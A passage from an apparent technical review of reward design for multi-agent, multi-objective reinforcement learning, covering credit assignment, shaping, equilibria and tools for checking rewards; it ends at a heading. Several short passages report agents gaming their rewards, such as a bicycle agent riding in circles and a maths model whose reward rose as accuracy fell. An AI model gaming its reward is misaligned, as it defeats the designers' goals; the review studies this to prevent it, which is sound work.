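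Assigning individual credit with an inaccurate model can work worse than giving every agent the shared reward. In a two-agent game where the reward depended on whether the agents' choices had the same parity, a model that added separate contributions gave a shortfall of 0.144, compared with 0.104 for the shared reward. Adding terms for pairs of actions reduced the shortfall to 0.084. But ten agents form 45 pairs, and an accurate model may also need terms for larger groups.

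The evidence from language models is limited to teams of four. On ten science questions, where agents were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, COSAC's average reward during training was 0.721, compared with 0.663 for the shared reward. On ten programming tasks, the averages were 0.948 and 0.867. One task accounted for 81% of that gain, and the two methods finished with the same reward in 22 of 30 comparisons. COSAC seems to have sped up learning more often than it improved the final result.

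### Language models as reward designers

Designers have recently started asking language models to write the rewards. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, tested this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. The agents share a reward for each delivery, but deliveries are too rare for the agents to learn much from that reward alone. A language model wrote short programs that gave each agent auxiliary rewards for intermediate progress.

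The researchers trained new agents with each of the first four programs and judged the programs only by the original delivery reward. They then gave the language model the results and measures of how the agents had coordinated, and it wrote a second round of four programs.

| Kitchen layout | Deliveries with the original reward | With the best second-round program |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 7.40 | 9.40 |
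| Agents must hand items to each other | 1.60 | 5.15 |
| Ring-shaped corridor | 0.15 | 7.65 |
| Agents have different access to ingredients | 11.55 | 19.05 |

The gains are large where the agents learned almost nothing from the original reward. But Urgun and Gungor compare the best of several programs with training on the delivery reward alone, not with auxiliary rewards written by an expert. They also report variation between test episodes rather than between training runs, so luck in training may explain part of the smaller gains. Judging programs by deliveries protects against choosing one that rewards useless activity, but it requires a true reward that the designer can measure. Urgun and Gungor used two agents in every experiment and leave larger groups to future work.

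In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) make the much broader claim that language models are making hand-written rewards for groups of agents obsolete, because a designer can describe the goal in ordinary language and let the model turn it into a reward. This is a position paper, and its main evidence comes from single-agent tasks. In one earlier project, Eureka, rewards written by GPT-4 did better than expert-written ones on 83% of 29 robotics tasks.

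Su and colleagues propose five experiments but do not report running any. One would increase the number of agents from 2 to 50, and they predict that the designer's effort would stay constant because the same instruction would work at every group size. They acknowledge that existing demonstrations typically involve 2 to 10 agents and that credit assignment would remain difficult in larger groups.

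Using the same instruction for every group size does not guarantee a factored reward. In the public-goods game, "Share the proceeds equally" rewards contributing when there are two agents but penalises it when there are four. A language model might avoid the problem by writing a difference reward instead. Testing that would require the kind of experiment that Su and colleagues propose, with a check of each agent's incentives at every group size.

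## Several objectives and several agents at once

When a task has several objectives and several agents, the designer must combine the objectives into a utility and give each agent credit for its part in the result. A method that works for one step can fail when combined with a method for the other.

The usual model is the multi-objective stochastic game, in which each agent receives a vector reward at every step, with one number per objective. *Multi-objective multi-agent decision making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) defines it for at least two agents and at least two objectives. Ten agents with three objectives receive 30 numbers per step in total.

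### One utility function or several

Rădulescu and colleagues classify multi-objective multi-agent games by whether the agents share a reward vector and whose utility counts. In the simplest case, the group shares both the reward vector and the utility function, like the staff of a company that weighs profit against environmental impact. A single agent could in principle control the whole group, but it would have to choose among every combination of the group's actions.

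Agents can also share a reward vector but value its components differently. Friends on holiday together get the same price, beach and museums, but one may care mostly about the price and another about the museums. In traffic, drivers have different priorities and also different travel times and fuel costs. A joint policy can then be Pareto-optimal for one driver and dominated for another, so the drivers may disagree about which policies to rule out.

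When agents have their own utility functions, the best policy for one can depend on the weights of another. In an example from Rădulescu and colleagues, two commuters each choose between a taxi, which costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, and a train, which costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. If both take the taxi, they split the fare. Suppose the first commuter values a minute at 0.50. Counting time, the train costs this commuter 20, a taxi alone costs 25 and a shared taxi costs 15, so the taxi is worth taking only if the other commuter takes it too. If the second commuter values a minute at 0.10, the train is always cheaper for them, and both should take the train. If the second commuter values a minute at 0.80, the taxi is always cheaper for them, and both should take the taxi. A designer who sets the second agent's weights wrongly can therefore make the first agent's policy wrong too.

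The designer may instead want the best outcome for the group as a whole, and pay the agents to bring it about. Such payments can be set so that agents have no reason to lie about their preferences. Rădulescu and colleagues note that this typically requires near-optimal policies and agents that can state their preferences exactly, and learning agents may not meet either requirement.

### Credit before or after combining

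A difference reward compares the group's result with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action. With several objectives, the designer can take the difference for each objective and then combine the differences, or combine the objectives first and then take the difference. The order can determine which action the agent learns to take.

Suppose the group's utility is the product of its totals on two objectives, and the other agents have produced (10, 0). The last agent can add (1, 1) or (0, 2), and its default is to add nothing.

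| Agent adds | Group total | Group utility | Differences, then multiplied | Multiplied, then difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 1) | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| (0, 2) | (10, 2) | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The group is short on the second objective, so adding (0, 2) is better than adding (1, 1). An agent trained on the product of its separate differences will still add (1, 1), because that product doesn't depend on what the rest of the group has produced. The product also rewards an agent that lowers both totals by 1, because its differences are −1 and −1, which multiply to +1.

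With a weighted sum, an agent's contribution is the same whether the weights are applied before or after subtracting the group's totals without that agent. With weights of 1 and 3, an agent that adds (1, 1) contributes 4 and one that adds (0, 2) contributes 6 in either order.

Taking the difference after applying the utility function ranks actions correctly for any utility function, but it can bring back the noise that difference rewards are meant to remove. If the other agents had produced (10, 10), adding (1, 1) would raise the product by 21 and adding (0, 2) by only 20, so the best action would change. With a weighted sum, the best action would not depend on what the other agents produced.

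Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017), in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, prove that separate difference rewards rank an agent's actions on each objective in the same order as the global rewards, for any number of agents and objectives. The product example is consistent with this, since adding (1, 1) is better on the first objective and adding (0, 2) is better on the second under both the global rewards and the difference rewards. The theorem does not cover what happens when the designer combines the objectives.

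#### Tests with 50 and 100 agents

In *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment Through Difference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Yliniemi and Tumer (2014) tested difference rewards on two tasks, each with two objectives. They computed a difference reward for each objective, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and combined the results by adding or multiplying them.

In the first task, 100 agents, 70 of one type and 30 of another, choose among seven bars. One objective is highest when each bar has five visitors, and the other when each bar has equal numbers of the two types. Agents trained with the sum of difference rewards came close to their final performance after 1,500 of the 15,000 training episodes. For every outcome that agents found with the global reward, or with a reward for their own bar, agents with difference rewards found one that dominated it. When Yliniemi and Tumer made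 20 agents selfish after training, hypervolume fell 98.4% less with the sum of difference rewards than with the global reward.

In the second task, 50 robots push a load to a target, and the objectives are to arrive quickly and to use little effort. The product of difference rewards did best. The sum of difference rewards did only about as well as the product of global rewards, so the rule for combining the objectives mattered about as much as the method of assigning credit. The sum also needed careful weights, because the robots learned to do nothing if saving effort had the larger weight at the start of training. Yliniemi and Tumer therefore began with all the weight on reaching the target and gradually moved it to saving effort.

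The product's success does not show that multiplying separate differences is safe. Yliniemi and Tumer judged each method by the range of trade-offs its agents found, not by whether the agents maximised a product that a designer cared about. Rescaling also keeps the differences from being negative, so two harmful effects cannot multiply into a positive reward.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers can also speed up learning with potential-based shaping, an auxiliary reward that guides exploration without changing the goal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem promising. An agent that moves from s to s′ receives an extra

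γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, each potential is added once and subtracted once, with matching discounts. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. The total is the same for every policy, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles. In an early experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, an ordinary auxiliary reward for keeping a simulated bicycle balanced taught the agent to ride in circles instead of to its destination.

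*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) extends this guarantee to vector rewards. Shaping shifts every policy's score on an objective by the same amount, so it cannot change which policies are Pareto-optimal, whether there is one agent or several.

Shaping also doesn't remove the limits of a weighted sum. Mannion and colleagues trained a simulated submarine to balance the value of a treasure against the time taken to reach it. The task has ten Pareto-optimal policies, but agents trained on weighted sums settled on only the two most extreme, with or without shaping. Good shaping led the agents to try more of the ten during training, but they didn't keep the others.

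#### The beach experiment

To compare shaping with difference rewards, Mannion, Duggan and Howley adapted the bar task to a beach with five sections, for which they could calculate all the Pareto-optimal outcomes in advance. They added two kinds of shaping to the global reward. One drew every agent to the middle section, which helps because, as in the El Farol bar problem, most agents crowd into one place under the best plans. The other spread the agents evenly across the sections.

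The table gives the number of Pareto-optimal outcomes found across 50 training runs, and the average hypervolume as a share of the best possible.

| Training reward | Outcomes found, 50 agents (of 12) | Outcomes found, 100 agents (of 19) | Hypervolume, 50 agents | Hypervolume, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards | 12 | 16 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Global, drawn to the middle | 10 | 0 | 92% | 85% |
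| Global, spread evenly | 1 | 0 | 73% | 59% |
| Global alone | 0 | 0 | 72% | 64% |
| Own section only | 0 | 0 | 60% | 58% |
| Random choices | 0 | 0 | 70% | 48% |

Difference rewards did best in both versions, and with 100 agents, poor shaping did worse than no shaping. Comparing group sizes is less informative because the ideal number of visitors per section also rose from three to five. The counts include every outcome that occurred during training, not just those the agents settled on. Because all the agents trained on equal weights, much of the variety in their outcomes came from exploration rather than from learning different trade-offs.

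The equal weights had different effects under different rewards because Mannion and colleagues divided each objective's reward by its range before adding them. With 100 agents, the range of the global reward was 16 times as large for crowding as for mixing, but the range of the difference reward was only about 7 times as large. A given improvement in mixing therefore counted for more than twice as much, relative to crowding, under the global reward. Taking the difference before or after the weighted sum gives the same result only if the weights stay the same, and rescaling the rewards separately changes them.

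#### Shaping can move the trade-off

Shaping never changes the best policy for a single agent whose reward is a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. With several agents, it preserves the set of Nash equilibria but can change which equilibrium the agents reach, and so alter the trade-off between objectives. Mannion and colleagues found this in a simulated power station. Nine agents each set the output of one generator, and a tenth generator supplied the rest of the demand. The reward combined fuel cost, emissions and a penalty for exceeding the tenth generator's limits.

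The table compares three kinds of shaping with unshaped training over 240,000 simulated hours. The first kind encouraged high output, the second encouraged low output, and the third encouraged low output from four agents and high output from the other five.

| Output encouraged | Change in cost | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| High | −2.5% | −4.1% |
| Mixed | −1.0% | −5.9% |
| Low | +4.8% | +40% |

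Encouraging high output gave the lowest cost, and the mixed version gave the lowest emissions, although the objective weights were the same throughout. Shaping added only to speed up learning may therefore change how a group balances its objectives. The low-output version made both objectives worse, even though it satisfied the same theorem.

### Credit without a fixed utility

A designer who has not yet chosen a utility function cannot combine the objectives and then take the difference. *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2024) instead measures an agent's effect on hypervolume. The method keeps a population of teams and compares the hypervolume of a set of teams with the hypervolume it would have if one agent in one team followed a default policy.

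For example, suppose a set contains two teams with scores of (4, 1) and (2, 3). Together they cover an area of 8, measured from (0, 0). If the second team would score (1, 2) without one of its agents, the area would fall to 5, so that agent's credit is 3. If the set contained only the second team, the same agent's credit would be 4. Credit therefore depends on both what the agent contributes to its own team and which trade-offs the other teams offer.

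Thakar and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated rovers with two objectives, one for each type of site the rovers could observe. It found better sets of trade-offs than NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm. They also tested a version that gave every agent the hypervolume of the whole set as its credit, without subtracting anything. This version also beat NSGA-II, and it did considerably better than the full method in an easy environment and slightly worse in a hard one.

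Thakar and colleagues conclude that giving credit to individual agents helps. But the simpler version of their algorithm gives every agent in a set the same credit, so that version's advantage over NSGA-II must come from something else, probably the way the algorithm builds each team from members of many earlier teams. The study's only evidence for individual credit is the small gain in the hard environment, over five runs. The method may also be hard to extend to many objectives, since the time to calculate hypervolume grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

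### Random choices that agents cannot share

A single agent can reach a compromise on average by switching at random between extremes, as the robot did when it tossed a coin to choose between Ana and Ben. Separate agents can do this only if they see the same coin toss. *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) gives a game where two agents share a reward vector and the group's utility is the product of its two entries.

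| | Second agent plays a | Second agent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent plays a** | (1, 1) | (0, 11) |
| **First agent plays b** | (11, 0) | (5, 5) |

If utility depends on the average outcome, the best policy is to choose between (11, 0) and (0, 11) with equal probability. The average outcome is then (5.5, 5.5), whose product is 30.25, compared with 25 if both agents always play b. Chouaki and colleagues point out that this policy, like the robot's coin toss, is worthless if the group needs both objectives in every round.

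Agents in this game also do better when they can coordinate. If each agent tosses its own coin, all four outcomes are equally likely, the average is (4.25, 4.25) and the product is 18.1. The best they can do with independent choices is to each play *a* 10% of the time, which gives an average of (5.05, 5.05) and a product of 25.5. A single agent controlling both players could reach a product of 30.25. A group may therefore be unable to reach average outcomes that one agent could easily reach, unless its members share a random signal or take turns.

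Chouaki and colleagues developed an algorithm for groups of agents that need a good balance between objectives in every episode, using a product utility known and fixed in advance. Each agent learns its own policy, which takes into account what the group has achieved so far. They tested the algorithm on a delivery task in which agents supply several types of household, and serving each type is a separate objective. They measured fairness by how well the worst-served type did relative to the best possible balance.

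With two agents and two types, the algorithm reached a median fairness of about 90% in under 300 steps. A central controller took about 350 steps to reach the same level, and agents that each served only one type took about 400. With three agents and three types, fairness was again about 90%, and agents that tracked only their own deliveries finished in about 180 steps, compared with 380 for agents that tracked the whole group's. Tracking less information did no harm here, but it requires that the designer can divide the group's reward among its members.

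### Games without an equilibrium

When agents have different utility functions, a designer often looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Every finite game with scalar rewards has one if agents can randomize their actions. Rădulescu and colleagues warn that with vector rewards, the existence of a solution can depend on whether agents apply their utility functions to each outcome or to the average outcome.

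For example, suppose two robots work for the two housemates, and each does five units of chores every evening, either all for Ana or all for Ben. The first robot's owner judges the average outcome by the better-served housemate, and the second robot's owner judges it by the worse-served one. If both robots help Ana, the average is (10, 0), and the second robot should switch to Ben. The average is then (5, 5), and the first robot should also switch to Ben. The second robot should then switch back to Ana, and so on without end.

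No pair of policies satisfies both robots, even if they act at random. Whatever mixture the first robot chooses, the second can choose the opposite mixture and bring the average to (5, 5), which is the second robot's best result. But (5, 5) is the first robot's worst result, and it can always do better by helping only one person.

The problem disappears if the owners judge each evening separately. Each joint action then has a fixed utility for each robot, so the game is ordinary. In its equilibrium, both robots toss coins, which gives the first an average utility of 7.5 and the second 2.5. An equilibrium also exists if both owners judge the average by the worse-served housemate, since each robot can then help a different person. The difficulty comes from the first owner's preference for extremes, which makes any mixture worse than at least one of the pure choices.

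Rădulescu and colleagues note that most work on multi-objective learning applies utility to average outcomes, while most game theory with vector rewards applies it to each outcome. Designers therefore cannot assume that existence results from game theory carry over to the agents they train.

#### Pareto-Nash equilibrium

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker condition that can always be met, called a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no agent can improve one of its objectives by changing its own policy without making another of its objectives worse.

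A Pareto-Nash equilibrium can be shown to exist by giving each agent any set of positive weights on its objectives, which produces an ordinary game with a Nash equilibrium. This is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could improve one objective without losing on another could also raise its weighted sum. Conversely, every Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for some positive weights. The outcomes one agent can reach while the others keep their policies form a convex solid with flat faces, so each of its Pareto-optimal outcomes maximises the weighted sum for some positive weights.

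This lets designers use existing methods for ordinary games. The definition guarantees a solution by leaving out the owners' utility functions, but the resulting condition can be too weak to be useful. In the game with two robots, the two totals always add up to 10, so neither robot can help one housemate more without helping the other less. Every joint policy is therefore a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, including one where both robots always help Ana and the second owner's utility is 0.

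Lin and colleagues also show how much data agents need to learn a game well enough to handle weights chosen later. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is

H⁴ × S² × A / ε²,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states and A is the number of joint actions. The number of objectives does not appear in this formula, but A grows exponentially with the number of agents. The result also assumes that the designer has a program that can find exact Nash equilibria, and leaves out the computing time this would take.

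The guarantee is that no agent can improve all of its objectives by more than ε by changing only its own policy. Adding an objective makes the guarantee easier to satisfy, because a policy change must then improve the new objective too in order to violate it. The amount of data needed may stay about the same partly because the guarantee is weaker.

### Whether the two difficulties multiply

The difficulties caused by more agents and more objectives could compound each other. In the public-goods example, an agent trained on the global reward needed 8(n − 1) trials of each action to detect a gain of 2 among the effects of the n − 1 other agents. Now suppose the global reward is the sum of d objectives, and each other agent independently adds 0 or 2 to each objective. If the agent's own choice affects only one objective, the gain is still 2 but the noise has d times the variance, so the agent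 needs 8(n − 1)d trials of each action.

| Agents | Trials with 1 objective | Trials with 10 objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 80 |
| 101 | 800 | 8,000 |

The effects of adding objectives and adding agents multiply here, but the designer can avoid this. An agent that receives each objective separately can ignore the nine objectives its choice does not affect, and again needs 800 trials in the larger group. A difference reward removes the noise, because the utility is a sum. Adding objectives also would not increase the noise in this way if each of the other agents could work on only one objective at a time, instead of affecting all of them at once.

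None of the experiments varies the number of agents and the number of objectives separately, so they do not show how the two interact in practice.

| Experiment | Agents | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Yliniemi and Tumer, bars | 100 | 2 |
| Yliniemi and Tumer, moving a load | 50 | 2 |
| Mannion and colleagues, beach | 50 or 100 | 2 |
| Mannion and colleagues, power station | 9 | 3, including the penalty |
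| Thakar and colleagues, rovers | 10 | 2 |
| Chouaki and colleagues, deliveries | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

The beach experiment varied the number of agents but kept two objectives, and the delivery experiment increased both together. A direct test would be to train groups of, say, 2, 10 and 100 agents on 2, 5 and 10 objectives in every combination, while keeping the conflict between objectives about the same. All six experiments used small simulated tasks, so they provide little evidence about groups of language models trained on several rewards at once.

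## Checking and correcting a reward function

No useful proxy is safe for every possible policy, so a designer has to test whether a particular one is good enough. Most designers write a reward function, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

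### What goes wrong when people design rewards

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts a small design task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent lives on a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The experts chose these numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings.

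Although the experts had only four numbers to set, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. 68% also overfitted their reward, meaning it suited the algorithm or settings they had chosen but did worse than some other reward across a wider range of algorithms or settings.

Booth and colleagues trace many of the wrong rewards to designers rating how good each situation is, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. For example, suppose a designer gives 1 for not being hungry, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty. If the food and water are six steps apart, an agent that stays by the water and drinks whenever it is thirsty earns about 0.36 per step. An agent that goes back and forth to eat earns at most 0.33, because it spends many steps walking while thirsty. The reward therefore favours staying by the water and going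 hungry, even though its ranking of the situations looks sensible.

To study overfitting more systematically, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the reward while varying the discount factor, the learning rate and the algorithm. The ranking of rewards under one setup was largely uncorrelated with the ranking under another. A reward chosen by trial and error with one algorithm may therefore fail with another. This evidence comes from one toy task with four reward values to set. Designers of real systems may take more care, but they usually have more values to set.

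In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found similar problems in published work on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in depth. At least 13 of the 19 rewarded driving habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as results. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

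Knox and colleagues then compared two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the trip with the crash a higher return.

The other two failed a stricter test, which finds the highest crash rate at which driving still earns more than staying parked. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and a crash earns −50. A car that succeeds with probability p earns 10p − 50(1 − p) on average, which is above zero whenever p is more than 5/6. Driving therefore earns more than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving would earn more at crash rates up to about 2,000 times what Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for a drunk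 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard does not apply, and the others came from research prototypes. A designer might also defend a small crash penalty because a large one can teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car's driving improves.

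All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the design of driving rewards still gets too little attention, and lists combining objectives among the main difficulties. Other recent studies have looked for ways to make the designer's job easier. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that people specified tasks about equally well with goals or rewards, but overwhelmingly preferred goals.

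### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

A designer can check part of a reward's ordering without training an agent on it:

1. Collect trajectories (records of what an agent did in an episode) that show clearly different behaviour.
2. Ask someone who knows the task to rank them, or to say which of two is better.
3. Calculate each trajectory's return under the reward.
4. Count how often the reward and the person agree.

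Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn these counts into the trajectory alignment coefficient, a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the reward's ranking and the person's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

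Suppose the rooms in the three-room house are worth [1, 1.5, 3] to the owner, and the reward counts clean rooms. The owner ranks five trajectories.

| Rooms cleaned | Owner's rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 3 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 3 | 2 |
| Attic | 4 | 1 |
| None | 5 | 0 |

Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order. The reward reverses one pair, the kitchen against the attic and bedroom, and ties another, the kitchen against the attic. The coefficient is (8 − 1)/√(10 × 9) = 0.74. Both of these pairs involve the kitchen, which suggests that the reward undervalues it. Raising the kitchen's reward from 1 to 2.5 raises the coefficient to 1.

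The designer does not need a true reward to calculate the coefficient. Rescaling the reward does not change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping, provided the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

#### Two studies with designers

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, and showed them an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. Three participants made no mistakes even without the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it had none of the errors a person might make.

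*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, harder test in which another 11 practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of trajectories, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. Five participants saw only the returns under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

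| Source of the weights | Landings on the target |
|---|---|
| Participants without the coefficient | 20% |
| Participants with the coefficient | 63% |
| Learned from the 148 comparisons, standard method | 50% |
| Learned from the 148 comparisons, using the coefficient | 70% |
| The task's default reward | 100% |

The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The average and standard error for the group without the coefficient match what one complete success and four complete failures would produce. The coefficient also saved little work. Participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

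Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program learn the weights. The coefficient is hard to optimise directly because it jumps when pairs swap places, so they replaced each pair's score of 1 or −1 with a smooth function of the difference in returns, tanh(α × difference). The program then adjusted the weights to maximise the average agreement. In Lunar Lander, the gain over the standard method was not statistically significant. Neither method matched the default reward, so 148 comparisons by one person were not enough to recover eight good weights reliably.

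### Why a good score may not survive training

The coefficient covers only the sampled trajectories, but training searches for whatever behavior earns the most reward, including behavior outside the sample. Suppose the designer in the house example tries the weights [1, 0.5, 2]. These weights rank all five trajectories in the owner's order, so the coefficient is 1. However, the robot never cleans the bedroom without the attic in those five trajectories, so the coefficient doesn't reveal that the weights favor the attic over the bedroom, while the owner prefers the bedroom. A robot with time for two rooms will clean the attic and kitchen, worth 4 to the owner, instead of the bedroom and kitchen, worth 4.5.

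The loss can be much larger if the sample misses a loophole. In the earlier example with twenty policies, the worst policy scored highest on the proxy. A random sample of five policies will miss it 75% of the time, and the coefficient will then be perfect.

Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the same problem in rewards learned from data. They prove that a low enough average error limits how bad the resulting policy can be. But a reward model with a low error on its data can still produce a very poor policy, mainly because optimisation moves the agent towards situations that were rare in the data.

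The number of trajectories needed depends on the task. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories were highly correlated with scores from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the coefficient in a racing game and found that it predicted people's preferences after training only when the dataset was large enough. Its main experiments collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the coefficient to help. By comparison, a full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs.

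Designers can also search for situations where the reward fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that proposes test environments likely to expose errors, so that the designer can revise the reward. In one example, a simulated car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a failure that a designer who tested only crowded roads would have missed. The method recovered better rewards than testing in random environments or in ones that looked difficult, but He and Dragan used a simulated designer who already had a correct reward in mind.

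### Recording each objective separately

The simplest safeguard is to record the score on each objective during training, as well as the total that the agent maximises. This requires only that the designer can measure the objectives. For auxiliary rewards, Knox and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers define the true reward separately and report both returns. They studied eight papers with auxiliary rewards in depth, and none clearly separated these from the true reward.

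In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, the total reward rose by more than a third while accuracy fell by almost two-thirds. A designer who saw only the total would have thought training was going well. Recording each objective's reward separately would have revealed the problem within a few steps, in time to stop training or to reward the easy objectives only when the answer was correct.

Recording each objective's score separately does not by itself correct the reward, and the records can mislead if a measure is faulty. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment, the readability score rose because the model was writing in the wrong language. The records also omit any objective that nobody measures. Knox and colleagues recommend separate reporting as good practice but do not test how many failures it would catch.

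### Tiered rewards

If some states are clearly better than others, a designer can choose rewards that rule out certain bad policies in any environment. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues consider tasks where an agent should reach a goal and avoid obstacles, and where reaching either ends the episode. One policy dominates another if, at every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some time step it is strictly better on at least one of these measures.

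A reward function can give goals the highest reward and obstacles the lowest, yet still lead an agent into an obstacle. Suppose each ordinary step earns −1, lava earns −2, the goal earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent next to the lava that must take four ordinary steps before reaching the goal earns about −3.4 by walking there and −2 by stepping into the lava. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions with this order for a small grid world, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies.

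Their tiered reward adds a condition:

obstacle reward < ordinary reward / (1 − γ) < goal reward

The middle term is the return from wandering forever, which is −10 in the example. An episode that ends at time t with reward r has a return of

−10 + γᵗ × (r + 10).

The second term is positive for any goal reward above −10, so reaching the goal earlier is better. It is negative for any obstacle reward below −10, so hitting an obstacle later is better. A policy that dominates another therefore always has a higher return, and the best policy cannot be dominated. The lava reward of −2 breaks the condition because it makes falling into lava better than wandering.

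This guarantee does not determine how much risk the agent should take. With a goal reward of 0 and a lava reward of −20, the agent would rather accept a 49% chance of ending up in lava than wander forever. With a lava reward of −1,000, it would accept only a 1% chance. Both lava rewards satisfy the condition and can produce Pareto-optimal policies, but most designers would find only one acceptable.

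The method also requires the designer to sort every state into tiers, which is difficult when states differ on several objectives, such as a clean house with an empty battery and a dirty house with a full one. With more than three tiers, all rewards must be zero or negative, and each non-zero reward must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times as large in magnitude as the reward for the tier above. If γ is 0.99 and the top two tiers have rewards of 0 and −1, the reward for the lowest of six tiers must be less than −100 million.

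### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind and may not have considered others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one rather than a complete definition of it.

In the paper's main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and prefers it to take dirt paths rather than cross grass. The training environment has no lava, so the designer forgets to mention it. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the written reward contains no information about whether lava is safe.

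To formalise this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each possible true reward by a list of weights w on features of the environment. The robot calculates how plausible each list is, given the written reward:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ lists how much of each feature an agent trained on the written reward encounters in the training environment, and w·φ is that agent's true return if w is correct. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand. Z(w) adjusts for some weights giving high returns to almost any behaviour. The robot then chooses a path that does well even under the worst of the plausible rewards.

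Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, a path across one lava cell takes three steps, and a path around it takes five. The written reward gives lava no extra penalty, so a robot that takes it literally crosses the lava. If the plausible extra penalty for lava ranges from 0 to 10, the worst-case return is −13 for crossing and −5 for going around, so the cautious robot goes around.

In grid-world experiments, this method greatly reduced the number of runs in which the robot entered lava. It also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It worked less well when the written reward depended on a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier's labels are not a weighted sum of the raw readings, which made it harder for the robot to infer a suitable reward and how uncertain that reward was.

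The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a pot of gold, which the robot would walk around, and suggest that the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The method also needs features that can express the true reward as a weighted sum, and it requires solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards.

Booth and colleagues' study gives mixed support to this approach. It confirms that people's written rewards are often poor definitions of what they want. But inverse reward design assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment it was written for, and about half of the experts wrote rewards that did not. Lowering β makes the robot treat the written reward as weaker evidence of what the designer wants, but it does not account for which kinds of mistakes people tend to make.

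### Repairing a reward with feedback

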